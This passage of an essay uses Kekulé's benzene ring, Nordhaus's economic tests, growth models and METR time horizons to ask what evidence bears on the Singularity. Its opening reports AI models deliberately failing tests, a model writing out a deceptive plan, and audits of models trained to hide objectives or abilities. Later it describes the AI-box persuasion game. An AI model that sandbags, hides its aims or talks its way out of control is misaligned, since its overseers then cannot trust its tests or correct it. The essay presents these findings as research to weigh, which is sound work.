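These findings weaken the charge that such claims are absurd. Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might deliberately fail tests sounded outlandish when Danaher wrote, but a model has since done so. The findings also confirm that good behaviour in a test proves less than it seems to, at least when the model can recognise the test.

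But they also make the treacherous turn less like sceptical theism, because the researchers found the deception by reading the model's reasoning and comparing its behaviour under different conditions. An even more direct check is to give a model a hidden intention and see whether other researchers can discover it, which theologians can't do with a god. In March 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, and the one that could only converse with it failed. In December 2025 researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute described a similar game with models trained to conceal their abilities, and the auditors couldn't reliably identify those models.

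These results don't show that present models have long-term hostile aims. The experimenters set up the conflict between honesty and another goal, and o3 did not conceal its plan well, since it wrote the plan where people could read it. Yudkowsky and Soares can cite the results as support for the view that models will deceive people when it serves a goal. Barnett and colleagues can reply that deliberately failing a test to avoid an unwelcome result is very human behaviour.

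If AI systems stopped improving on tests, a defender of the feedback claim could say that they were playing dumb, and then no measurement could count against an intelligence explosion. The defender would need independent evidence of hidden ability, such as scores that jump when researchers retrain the model on a few correct answers. Without such evidence, flat scores should count against the claim. A more capable model might one day recognise every test and leave no evidence of its plans. Its good behaviour would then not show whether its aims were friendly or hostile, and anyone who thought it hostile would need other evidence.

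## What turned Kekulé's benzene ring from an inspiration into a scientific hypothesis?

The German chemist August Kekulé said that the idea for the structure of benzene came to him while he dozed by a fire. It became one of the most successful ideas in chemistry, and chemists don't reject it because of its origin. Critics who trace belief in the Singularity to religion or science fiction, however, usually mean to discredit it. Benzene is a liquid that Michael Faraday isolated from lighting gas in 1825. Each molecule has six carbon atoms and six hydrogen atoms, and Kekulé proposed in 1865 that the carbon atoms form a ring. Nobody could see a molecule, so for more than sixty years all the evidence for the ring was indirect.

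### A theory drawn in sausages

In 1858, Kekulé and Archibald Couper independently proposed how atoms link up in molecules, with four bonds for each carbon atom and one for each hydrogen atom. The historian of chemistry Alan Rocke, in *It Began with a Daydream*, notes that these rules allow more than 200 arrangements of benzene's twelve atoms. Drawing a possible structure was therefore much easier than giving reasons to prefer it over the others.

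Kekulé's friend Adolphe Wurtz presented the theory to the chemical society in Paris on 27 January 1865. Kekulé drew each carbon atom as a sausage four times as long as a hydrogen atom, because it forms four times as many bonds. The six sausages lay in a row, with arrows at the ends to show that the row closes into a ring, and every second link was a double bond. Kekulé wrote that replacing one hydrogen atom with another atom or group should give only one compound, and that replacing two, three or four should "probably" give three compounds each. He didn't call the ring a hexagon or explain how he got these numbers.

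Kekulé had little confidence in the paper. Two weeks before Wurtz presented it, Kekulé told his former student Adolf Baeyer that it was a "swindle" in which "the good parts are not new, and the new parts not good". By April he was telling Baeyer that his laboratory was looking for facts "to prove or disprove" the theory. Early in 1866 he published a longer paper with much more evidence, and most leading chemists soon accepted the theory.

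### The snake

In March 1890, chemists gathered in Berlin to celebrate the benzene theory's twenty-fifth anniversary, and Kekulé told them how he had thought of it. He said he had been making little progress on his textbook in Ghent and had dozed off by the fire. He saw long rows of atoms twisting like snakes, until one snake seized its own tail. He woke and spent the rest of the night working out the consequences. He also said he had first pictured atoms joining up while riding a London omnibus in 1855. He advised the audience to learn to dream, but to "beware of publishing our dreams till they have been tested by waking understanding", in the translation quoted by Today in Science History.

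In August 1984, "Kekulé's Dreams: Fact or Fiction?", by the chemist John Wotiz and Susanna Rudofsky, challenged the dream story. The Science History Institute's archive record, *Chemistry in Britain, Vol. 20, No. 8, August 1984*, lists it as "the article that started the ruckus". Critics of Kekulé point out that he knew of earlier drawings. Auguste Laurent had published a hexagonal symbol for a compound related to benzene in 1854, and Joseph Loschmidt, a schoolteacher in Vienna, had drawn the core of such compounds as a circle in 1861. These critics argue that Kekulé invented the dream to avoid sharing the credit. The science writer Philip Ball (2015), in *chemistry in soft focus*, repeats Wotiz's joke that nobody has to give footnotes for a dream. Ball also finds the two visions suspiciously alike and rather mundane, more like a computer simulation than a dream.

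Rocke believes Kekulé was sincere. By 1890 nobody, including Couper and Loschmidt, had disputed his priority, so he had no rival to cheat. He was old and frail and spoke solemnly, and his listeners took the story seriously. A parody from 1886, in which monkeys hold on to one another in a ring, may also mean he had been telling the story for years. This evidence supports Kekulé's honesty more than his memory, since he was describing an evening about 28 years earlier, and Rocke accepts that nobody can be certain it happened. He also allows that one of the earlier drawings may have unconsciously influenced Kekulé. According to Linda Hall Library's *August Kekulé*, most historians see no reason to doubt the story.

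The dispute affects how much credit Kekulé deserves, but not the structure of benzene. Laurent's hexagon was part of a theory of crystals and didn't show linked atoms. Loschmidt used his circle as a placeholder because he thought chemists knew too little to choose a structure. Kekulé gave evidence for a ring, which neither of them had done.

Kekulé could hardly have made a case for the ring at the time of the reverie, which Rocke dates to early 1862 if it happened. Chemists then believed that they had found two forms of benzene and a related compound with only five carbon atoms. Rocke thinks these supposed facts would have ruled out the ring. Other chemists showed in 1863 and 1864 that they were errors, and around the same time evidence began to suggest that replacing two of benzene's hydrogen atoms generally gave three different compounds. Kekulé may have had the same picture in his mind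 throughout, but he could make a case for it only at the end of this period.

### One, three and three

If benzene's ring is a regular hexagon, geometry determines how many different compounds a chemist can make by replacing some of its hydrogen atoms with bromine.

One bromine atom gives only one compound, because turning the hexagon can bring any corner to the top. Two bromine atoms can occupy fifteen pairs of corners. The corners are neighbours in six of these pairs, have one corner between them in six, and are opposite in three. Turning the hexagon can move any pair to the place of any other pair of the same kind, so there are three compounds, which chemists call *ortho*, *meta* and *para*.

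Three bromine atoms can be placed on the six corners in twenty ways. If the corners are numbered 1 to 6, six of these arrangements have three corners in a row, such as 1, 2, 3. Two use every second corner, 1, 3, 5 and 2, 4, 6. The other twelve have two neighbouring corners and a third apart from them, such as 1, 2, 4. Each pattern is one compound, so there are again three. Four bromine atoms leave two hydrogen atoms, which can be placed in three ways relative to each other, so there are three compounds in this case too.

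Other structures would give different numbers of compounds. Couper's work had implied a straight chain, CH₂=C=CH–CH=C=CH₂, in which the hydrogen atoms at the ends differ from those in the middle. Replacing one hydrogen atom should therefore give two compounds, but chemists found only one. Another chain, CH₃–C≡C–C≡C–CH₃, passes that test because its six hydrogen atoms all have the same surroundings. It fails when bromine replaces two hydrogen atoms, because the bromine atoms must be at either the same end or opposite ends, which gives only two compounds.

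Kekulé already knew some of the compounds he was explaining, so the count of three was only partly a prediction. But it also applied to compounds nobody had made yet. Each time chemists replaced two hydrogen atoms with a new pair of identical atoms or groups, they could have found a fourth compound. The absence of a fourth was weak evidence at first, when few people had looked, but it became stronger as chemists prepared and purified many of these compounds.

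### The missing fourth compound

Kekulé's own version of the ring predicted four dibromobenzenes rather than three. Because its single and double bonds alternate, two neighbouring bromine atoms could sit on carbon atoms joined by either a single or a double bond, which should give two different *ortho* compounds. Chemists found only one. Benzene also didn't react like other compounds with double bonds. Bromine quickly adds to an ordinary double bond, but it hardly reacts with benzene unless a catalyst is present, and then it replaces a hydrogen atom.

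In 1872 Kekulé suggested that the single and double bonds constantly change places. He thought of a bond as repeated collisions between two atoms. In one short interval a carbon atom would strike one neighbour twice and the other once, and in the next interval the numbers would be reversed. On average all six bonds in the ring would be the same, so the fourth compound would not exist.

This looks like the sort of repair that Lakatos distrusted, since Kekulé made it to explain a failure he already knew about. But it also had consequences that chemists could check. Ozone cuts molecules at their double bonds. If it cuts up *ortho*-xylene, a benzene ring with methyl groups on two neighbouring carbon atoms, the fragments depend on where the double bonds are:

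- With a double bond between the two methyl groups, each molecule gives one piece of glyoxal and two of methylglyoxal.
- With a single bond there, each molecule gives two pieces of glyoxal and one of dimethylglyoxal.

An equal mixture should give the three products in the proportions 3:2:1. In 1932 A. A. Levine and A. G. Cole found all three, and in 1941 the Dutch chemists J. P. Wibaut and P. W. Haayman reported proportions close to these.

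Kekulé was right that the six links are equivalent, but by then physicists and chemists had replaced his explanation. In the early 1930s Erich Hückel and Linus Pauling used quantum mechanics to argue that the bonds don't change places. The extra electrons spread evenly around the ring, which also makes it unusually stable and explains why benzene doesn't react like a compound with ordinary double bonds.

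### Ladenburg's prism

In 1869 the chemist Albert Ladenburg proposed a different structure, with the six carbon atoms at the corners of a triangular prism and a single bond along each of its nine edges. Each carbon atom is bonded to three other carbons and one hydrogen, which uses up its four bonds. The prism has no double bonds, so it avoids both of the ring's difficulties.

The triangular prism also gives the right number of compounds. Of its fifteen pairs of corners, six lie along the edges of the two triangles, three along the edges that connect the triangles, and six on the diagonals of the rectangular sides. The hexagon also has three kinds of pair, in groups of the same sizes. In both shapes, the sets of three corners fall into groups of two, six and twelve.

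| Structure | One bromine atom | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couper's chain | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Chain with hydrogen only at its ends | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ring with fixed alternating bonds | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Ring with six equal links | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ladenburg's prism | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Compounds that chemists found | 1 | 3 | 3 |

(The table ignores compounds that differ only in how the same links are arranged in space, such as mirror images.)

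The counts agree because the hexagon and the prism have matching symmetries. If we number the hexagon's corners 1 to 6 in order, the corners of the prism's top triangle 1, 3 and 5, and the corners directly below them 4, 6 and 2, every turn or flip of the hexagon rearranges the numbers in the same way as some turn or reflection of the prism. Counting the products therefore can't show which structure is right, no matter how many hydrogen atoms a chemist replaces, or with what.

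Wilhelm Körner, whom Kekulé had hired as an assistant in Ghent, took isomer counting much further. According to McBride's *Determining Chemical Structure by Isomer Counting (1869)* (2009), most chemists then found structures by inspired guessing, whereas Körner used strict logic. He proved that all six hydrogen positions in benzene are equivalent, but few people noticed because he worked in Palermo, far from the leading chemists.

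A proof of this kind can use the three hydroxybenzoic acids, which each have a hydroxyl group in a different position relative to an acid group. Removing the acid group turns all three into phenol. The three positions must therefore be equivalent, and similar steps show that the other positions are too.

In 1874 Körner showed how to identify the three benzene compounds with two bromine atoms. A chemist adds a third bromine atom to each and counts the products. The *para* compound gives one, the *ortho* compound two, and the *meta* compound three. The compound that melts at 87°C gives only one product, so its bromine atoms must be opposite each other. This was a more demanding test than the original count because the ring also had to predict how the compounds turn into one another. But the prism passes it too, if its diagonal pairs are treated as *ortho*.

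Chemists needed predictions that differed between Kekulé's ring and a rival structure, the prism. According to the Science Museum's *Model of space formulae for Benzene*, the prism rivalled Kekulé's formula for a time but could not explain the properties of some compounds with two substituents. For example, *ortho* groups readily react with each other to close a small extra ring, as expected if they are on neighbouring carbon atoms, but in the prism the carbon atoms in *ortho* positions are not bonded to each other. In the 1880s Baeyer added hydrogen to benzene derivatives and obtained ordinary six-carbon rings with the groups where Kekulé's formula put them.

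Another difference between the ring and the prism emerged after 1874, when chemists began to think about molecules in three dimensions. A flat ring with two bromine atoms on it is identical to its mirror image. In the prism, two bromine atoms on a diagonal can slope to the left or to the right, and no rotation turns one arrangement into the other. If the prism were correct, *ortho* compounds should therefore exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, which chemists can identify because they rotate polarised light in opposite directions. Chemists who looked for these forms found none.

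### Lonsdale's crystals

In 1929 Kathleen Lonsdale, a crystallographer in Leeds, published an X-ray study of hexamethylbenzene, which has a methyl group in place of each of benzene's hydrogen atoms. Unlike benzene, it forms good crystals at room temperature. The atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays more strongly in some directions than in others. Lonsdale calculated the pattern that different arrangements of atoms would produce and compared the results with her measurements. Within the accuracy of those measurements, the ring's six carbon atoms lay in a plane and formed a regular hexagon with sides of about 0.142 nanometres.

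This excluded the prism and a ring bent up and down like the ones in diamond. It didn't exclude Kekulé's changing bonds, because an X-ray measurement averages over a huge number of molecules and a long time. Lonsdale needed a good deal of theory to get from spots on a photographic plate to the positions of atoms, but on Shapere's definition she had still observed the ring directly, since the X-rays carried information from the atoms to the plate. Her method was also valuable because it relied on different auxiliary assumptions from the chemists'. If they had been making some systematic mistake about which compounds were pure, it would not have affected her results.

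By 1929 chemists had been using Kekulé's ring for more than sixty years, and it had helped the German dye industry grow large. Hardly any chemists needed Lonsdale to persuade them that benzene was a ring, though its exact shape was still in question.

### The origin of an idea and the reasons for it

In 1938 the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, in which someone arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, in which people give reasons to accept it. He thought philosophers should study justification and leave discovery to psychology. Carl Hempel illustrated the distinction in a 1966 textbook with Kekulé's dream of a snake. He argued that no rule leads from data to a theory, so scientists have to invent hypotheses and may take them from any source, provided they then test them. Kekulé therefore needed the same evidence for the ring as he would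 have if the idea had come from somewhere else.

The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. People commit it when they dismiss the Singularity because a novelist wrote about it, or believe in it because a brilliant mathematician thought of it. Learning where a belief came from, like learning that it has a religious motive, can remove a reason to hold it but doesn't give a reason to reject it.

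Other philosophers have objected that Reichenbach's division is incomplete. Norwood Russell Hanson argued in the 1950s and 1960s that scientists can have good reasons for suggesting a kind of hypothesis before they have reasons for accepting it. Larry Laudan later added a stage between discovery and acceptance, the context of pursuit. Scientists can't investigate every idea, and if they are solving problems quickly with one theory, it may deserve more work even if an older rival still has better evidence.

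Kekulé's reverie supports this objection better than it supports Hempel. He had spent years drawing chains of carbon atoms, and his own rules for bonds already excluded most of the shapes he might have seen in the fire while dozing. A ring obeyed those rules, which was reason enough to spend a night working on it, but not to publish it. A reason to pursue an idea can be quite weak. For example, Roache's point that an unlikely disaster can deserve concern may justify research on an intelligence explosion, but it isn't evidence that one is coming.

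### Novels, chimpanzees and a man in a box

In Vernor Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, the characters skip over a period of history and emerge to find that everyone else has disappeared, perhaps in a Singularity. The book makes the idea vivid but can't make it more probable, because Vinge could have written an equally vivid book in which progress stopped. Analogies and thought experiments are harder to judge, since people use them in arguments and often treat them as evidence.

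*Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, a post by a member of the forum that Yudkowsky founded, gives reasoning by analogy as a reason for leaving. One example is the argument that people can't predict a superintelligent machine, just as a chimpanzee can't predict a person. The writer replied that humans, unlike chimpanzees, can use mathematical models to reason about things they can't picture, such as the eleven-dimensional space of string theory. An analogy doesn't specify the conditions under which it holds, so anyone using one as evidence has to show that the two cases are alike in the respect that matters, and here there is an obvious difference.

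A commenter noticed that the post also relies on an analogy, because it recommends studying dangerous AI the way astronomers study dangerous asteroids, by finding out what they don't know and then building telescopes and probes. The commenter agreed that experiments are excellent when possible, but pointed out that nobody can run a controlled trial on whole universes, and that experiments don't show which hypotheses are worth testing. Researchers who insist on experiments may also neglect an important question because an easier one is available.

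The writer then narrowed the complaint to thought experiments, arguing that they can show people that they are confused, but that people should then find a real test and not change their beliefs because of a thought experiment alone. Einstein used thought experiments beautifully to introduce special relativity, but measurements proved him right. Another commenter answered that picking out one hypothesis as worth testing already means treating it as more probable than before. The writer disagreed, saying that this at most reveals an inconsistency in what people already believed, or data they had not fully considered.

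If Kekulé had picked the benzene ring at random from about 200 possible structures, choosing it would not have made it more probable. But he would have had reason to consider it more probable once he noticed that it explained why benzene forms only one compound with a single bromine atom. He already knew that fact about benzene, so his thinking would only have shown him what the evidence implied. People need thought experiments because, unlike an ideal reasoner, they don't see every implication of their evidence at once.

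Galileo gave a famous example of a thought experiment. Suppose that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones, and that someone ties a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair is heavier than either stone, so it should also fall faster. Without dropping anything, Galileo had given people a good reason to doubt their belief that heavy bodies fall faster. The philosopher John Norton concludes that thought experiments are arguments and are only as good as their premises.

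By that standard, Good's thought experiment supports his first step, that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, but the intelligence explosion needs a further premise about the pace of improvement. Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which he answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding a word, likewise sets no limit on what a machine can do.

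The forum writer was also unimpressed by the AI-box game, which Yudkowsky invented. One player acts as an AI confined to a computer and tries, in a typed conversation, to persuade the other player, the guard, to release it. Supporters cite games in which the guard gave in. The writer objected that the rules favour the AI and that the game has little to do with how anyone would develop or control such a machine. The game is still an experiment, because real people decide whether to release the AI. It provides some evidence about how well people resist persuasion, but it doesn't test whether superhuman AI will ever exist.

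### A count for the Singularity

Any chemist could derive the number three from the hexagon. Even Hermann Kolbe, the one prominent German chemist who flatly rejected Kekulé's theory, could have counted the pairs of corners and got the same answer. People who make claims about the Singularity seldom give their opponents a prediction they can derive this way. More often they state what they expect to see, and an opponent can't tell whether the claim requires it. Nearly everyone already predicts that AI systems will become more capable, so that prediction doesn't distinguish a forecaster's claim from its rivals, just as having six carbon atoms doesn't distinguish any of the 200 structures from the others.

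The feedback claim could give numerical predictions if its defenders gave a value for *r*, the ratio of one generation's development time to the previous one's. If the first generation takes 24 months and *r* is 0.75, the next three should take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months. If AI contributes nothing to the pace, and effort and difficulty stay the same, each generation should take 24 months. If each design problem is a quarter harder than the last and nothing makes up for it, the first three generations should take 24, 30 and 37.5 months. A record of a few generations could be enough to tell these three possibilities apart.

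But laboratories might also spend more on each generation, hiring more people and buying more computers, and this alone could shorten the intervals to 18, 13.5 and 10 months. Those intervals would therefore not establish the feedback claim, just as finding three compounds did not establish that benzene was a ring, since a prism structure would also allow three. Only the feedback claim implies that the intervals should keep shrinking if spending on people and computers stays fixed while AI systems do a growing share of the research.

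The possibility claim needs a different test, and its opponents are partly responsible for providing one. If Penrose is right that mathematicians grasp truths no computation can reach, there should be some kind of problem that people keep solving and machines keep failing, regardless of the machines' computing power. An opponent who named such a problem in advance would take a risk like Kekulé's. A machine that solved it would be evidence against the opponent's view, just as a fourth dibromobenzene would have been evidence against the regular hexagon.

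## Which present measurements bear on the Singularity?

Some researchers have tried to derive predictions about the Singularity that opponents can check. The Yale economist William Nordhaus made the first thorough attempt. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015), he asked what American economic statistics should show if cheap computing were about to make growth explode. He defined the Singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year. That definition is narrower than the claim that machines will surpass people, but government statisticians already collect the data.

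### Nordhaus's seven tests

Nordhaus's model depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch to whatever becomes cheaper. Suppose the price of computing falls by 10% relative to everything else. If people then buy over 10% more of it, relative to everything else, its share of spending rises, and the fastest-improving part of the economy gradually comes to make up most of it. If they buy less than that, its share shrinks, and overall growth increasingly depends on the parts that improve slowly. Nordhaus notes that electronic goods can't replace food.

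The same logic applies to production. In one simulation he held labour constant, let information technology improve by 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about seventy years. From such models he derived one test of what consumers buy and six of how firms produce.

| What a Singularity requires | What the US data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | Up to 90 kinds of consumer spending, 1929–2013: on the whole a slight shift the other way | Negative |
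| Productivity growth speeds up | Averaged 1.3% a year over 1949–2014, and was no faster after 1990 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | Rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive, but only 80% by about 2100 |
| Capital goods become cheaper, relative to wages, at a growing rate | Fell 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in the 1990s and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
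| Capital grows much faster than output | Grew slightly more slowly than output in all three periods | Negative |
| Information capital becomes most of all capital | Software, research and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive, but over a century away |
| Wage growth speeds up | 1.8% a year in 1960–1990, 2.0% in the 1990s and 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

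Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity was not near. Computers' share of consumer spending did rise from about 2.0% to 2.6% in the decade after 2000, much as an optimist would hope and almost exactly as an elasticity of 1.25 predicts. But the sector was so small that it could raise the growth of total consumption only from 1.20% to 1.26% a year.

Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, thought that the statistics missed a productivity boom in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus replied that businesses buy most information technology, so any benefit to them would show up in their own measured productivity. Consumers' purchases of information technology came to about 2.5% of the economy. He supposed that statisticians underestimated productivity growth for these products by as much as 10% a year, and calculated that this would hide 0.025% of growth a year. The correct product is 0.25%, nearly a fifth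 of average productivity growth, which is still far too little to hide explosive growth.

He made a similar mistake about hardware. He took the brain's capacity to be a quintillion (10¹⁸) operations per second and expected supercomputers to reach it by 2017, but he had overstated the speed of 2015's fastest machine tenfold. With the correct speed, his growth rate gives 2021, and an American supercomputer passed that threshold in 2022. The hardware trend held up well, but nothing in particular happened when the machine reached that speed.

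The tests bear on the date claim and the economic side of the feedback claim, but not on whether people can build a superhuman machine. They count mainly against the view that an explosion was already under way in 2015. Someone who expected an explosion to start in 2035 and someone who expected none would both have predicted ordinary figures up to 2014, so the likelihood ratio between their views is close to 1. In a forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant took the tests as evidence against an early Singularity, but objected that Nordhaus used fairly short-term data and a model with strong assumptions about how technology changes.

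### The tests in 2026

In the journal version, Nordhaus (2021) replaced the tests of capital prices and wages with two others, for whether capital can readily replace labour and whether the statistics are missing productivity growth. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of his six tests and adds others. The lab's researchers dropped the ratio of capital to output because they disagreed with him that it should rise. They expect each unit of capital eventually to produce more and more, which would make the ratio fall. Researchers need to agree on which direction would support a claim before they can use a measurement like this to test it.

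On 1 July 2026 the lab rated two of its twelve indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral. Overall, it saw "no decisive evidence". The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital. Output growth and productivity growth, which a Singularity is supposed to change most, were both neutral.

The researchers rate each series by comparing it with its own past. They fit a trend to data up to 2019, hold it flat from 2010 onwards and simulate how far ordinary fluctuations might carry the series from there. A current value in the top fifth of these simulations counts as mild evidence, and one in the top twentieth as strong. Chance alone would put two or three of the twelve series in the top fifth, and six are there. But several of the six measure overlapping things, such as software and computing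 equipment. And because the trend is held flat, a share that keeps rising as it did before 2019 counts as evidence. Both strong indicators are shares of this kind, so decades of ordinary computerisation could explain them.

Real interest rates are the most interesting of the mild indicators because they could rise before anything else. People who expect to be far richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. Rates are high but not clearly outside their historical range, and heavy government borrowing can also raise them.

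Some economists are more impressed by recent figures. Fortune (2026) quoted Stephen Brown, of the consultancy Capital Economics, as saying in February that AI was "making a large contribution to productivity growth". He noted that output in information and communications rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. Output per worker therefore rose, but that doesn't show that AI was the cause, and the Stanford lab found no break in productivity for the economy as a whole. If growth and productivity are still ordinary in the mid-2030s, that will be strong evidence against current predictions of an economic explosion by then.

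### The feedback claim as an equation

AI could speed up AI research for some time before economic statistics showed it. Economists test the feedback claim more directly with a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Here, *A* is the level of AI software, measured by how little computation it takes to train a model to a given ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

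If *L* people do the research, the model gives the rate of progress as

d*A*/d*t* = *cL^λA*^(1−*β*)

Here *c* sets the speed and *λ* measures the return to research effort. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate by 2^*λ*, which is less than 2 if *λ* is below 1, as it is when people duplicate each other's work. The other exponent, *β*, measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better. Thorstad's objection that researchers use up the easy ideas first is in effect a claim that *β* is large.

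Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Better software then means more or better researchers, so *A* takes the place of *L*:

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

Dividing by *A* gives a growth rate of *cA*^(*λ*−*β*). If *λ* is larger than *β*, so that the ratio *λ*/*β* is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and *A* becomes infinite at a definite date. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If *λ* is smaller, growth continues but the percentage rate keeps falling.

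Researchers usually call this ratio *r*, and from here on *r* means *λ*/*β*. It differs from the ratio of one machine generation's development time to the previous one's, which has to be *below* 1 for an explosion. If each generation doubles *A*, it takes 2^(*β*−*λ*) times as long as the one before, which is less than 1 exactly when *r* is more than 1.

The table shows *A* for three values of *β*, with *c* = 0.5 a year, *λ* = 0.6 and *A* starting at 1.

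| Years | *β* = 0.5 (*r* = 1.2) | *β* = 0.6 (*r* = 1) | *β* = 0.7 (*r* ≈ 0.86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.65 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 17.8 | 12.2 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 148 | 58 |
| 19 | 10 trillion | 13,400 | 795 |
| 20 | infinite | 22,000 | 1,024 |

In the explosive case, the first doubling takes about 16 months and each later one takes 93% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into twenty years. As with Solomonoff's speed explosion, physical limits would intervene before then.

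After one year, the explosive case is only about 2.5% ahead of the slowest, and nobody can measure software progress that precisely. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates of its speed that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending partly on the size of the models and on how much of the training process each estimate covers. One good year therefore fits both cases, just as the three dibromobenzenes fitted both the ring and the prism proposed as structures for benzene. After five years, the explosive case is nearly twice as far along as the slowest. A careful observer could detect that difference if nothing else had changed, but companies have been adding people and computers the whole time.

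### Is *r* above 1?

Economists can estimate *r* using data from years when people did the research. In the first equation, the growth rate of *A* is *cL^λA*^(−*β*), which stays constant only if *λ* times the growth rate of *L* equals *β* times the growth rate of *A*. So when software and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort.

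The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected give a wide range of values for *r*. Staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year in the early 2020s. Given that growth, *r* is between 1.0 and 1.6 if software improved threefold a year, and between 2.1 and 3.3 if it improved tenfold. But researchers also need computers for experiments, and the total stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If research effort grew as fast as the stock of chips and software improved threefold, *r* is about 0.92.

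Published estimates are more careful than this but hardly more precise. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares statistical methods for such estimates and applies them to several kinds of research, including software. (Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later helped found Mechanize and wrote the essay about unfalsifiable stories of doom.) A later essay, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, gives estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. The ranges include values above and below 1, and the essay describes the data on research effort and results as poor.

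The choice of data can greatly change an estimate of *r*. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the efficiency of image recognition doubled every nine months, while OpenAI, which held the level of ability fixed, estimated that it doubled every sixteen months. Replacing the first figure with the second lowers an estimated *r* of 3 to about 1.7.

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, with a middle value of 1.2. If we spread the probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that *r* is above 1 is about 58%.

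Even a high *r* may not last. Suppose *r* starts at 1.7 and falls steadily to zero as software approaches a physical limit of ten billion times its present efficiency. Then *r* would fall by 0.17 with each tenfold improvement and reach 1 after about four of them, so software would become roughly ten thousand times more efficient before growth began to slow. Anyone who expects a Singularity would still have to show that this gain is enough for superhuman intelligence.

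### A thousand researchers and one computer

The main objection to these estimates is that AI research requires experiments as well as thinking. Researchers have to train models to find out which ideas work, and better software may not much reduce the resources those experiments need. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* acknowledges that, if so, the simple model overstates the case for an explosion.

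How badly this matters depends, once again, on an elasticity of substitution, this time between thinking and computing power. Let *L* be the amount of thinking and *E* the computing power for experiments. With an elasticity of one half and equal weights, research effort is

1/(0.5/*L* + 0.5/*E*)

If *L* rises from 1 to 1,000 while *E* stays at 1, effort doesn't even double. With an elasticity of 2 the formula is

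(0.5√*L* + 0.5√*E*)²

and the same increase raises effort about 266-fold. An army of artificial researchers would be nearly useless in the first case and enormously productive in the second.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used records from four AI laboratories to try to measure how easily thinking can replace computing power. Their basic model suggested that the substitution is fairly easy, but they found that it isn't when they allowed for the need to run experiments at the scale of the largest current models. Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive, which seems right because they conflict.

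*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* suggests that such bottlenecks could cut the returns to research about threefold, to below 1. If we divide Davidson and Houlden's whole range by three, the chance that *r* is above 1 falls from 58% to about 8%. Another forum essay, *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process*, says that nobody can yet measure the most important unknown in its model of research on a fixed stock of computers, and that there is no comparable historical case. So historical data can't establish or refute the feedback claim.

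### Tasks that take a person sixteen hours

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has produced the best-known measure of AI progress. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. In May 2026, it estimated a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

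METR added that its present tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. The most capable models are now beyond that range, and a rising lower bound on their horizons can't show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. METR's January table shows the horizon doubling every 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, puts the doubling time at roughly four months.

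Horizons bear mainly on the date claim, because people can extend the trend and see whether it holds. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. Counting from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview, models would reach a one-month horizon in spring 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months, or in spring 2028 if it doubles every seven. They would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in summer 2028 or spring 2030, respectively. If no model can complete year-long tasks half the time by the end of 2030, both versions of the trend will have failed, and so will forecasts of the Singularity that depend on them.

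Longer horizons also give the possibility claim some support. If horizons stayed at the same length for many years, however much computing power developers added, that would begin to count against the claim. Longer horizons are much weaker evidence for the feedback claim, because companies have been spending more on every generation of models. A rapidly rising horizon also isn't necessarily an intelligence explosion, since a model that could do half the tasks at every length would have an infinite horizon without being infinitely intelligent.

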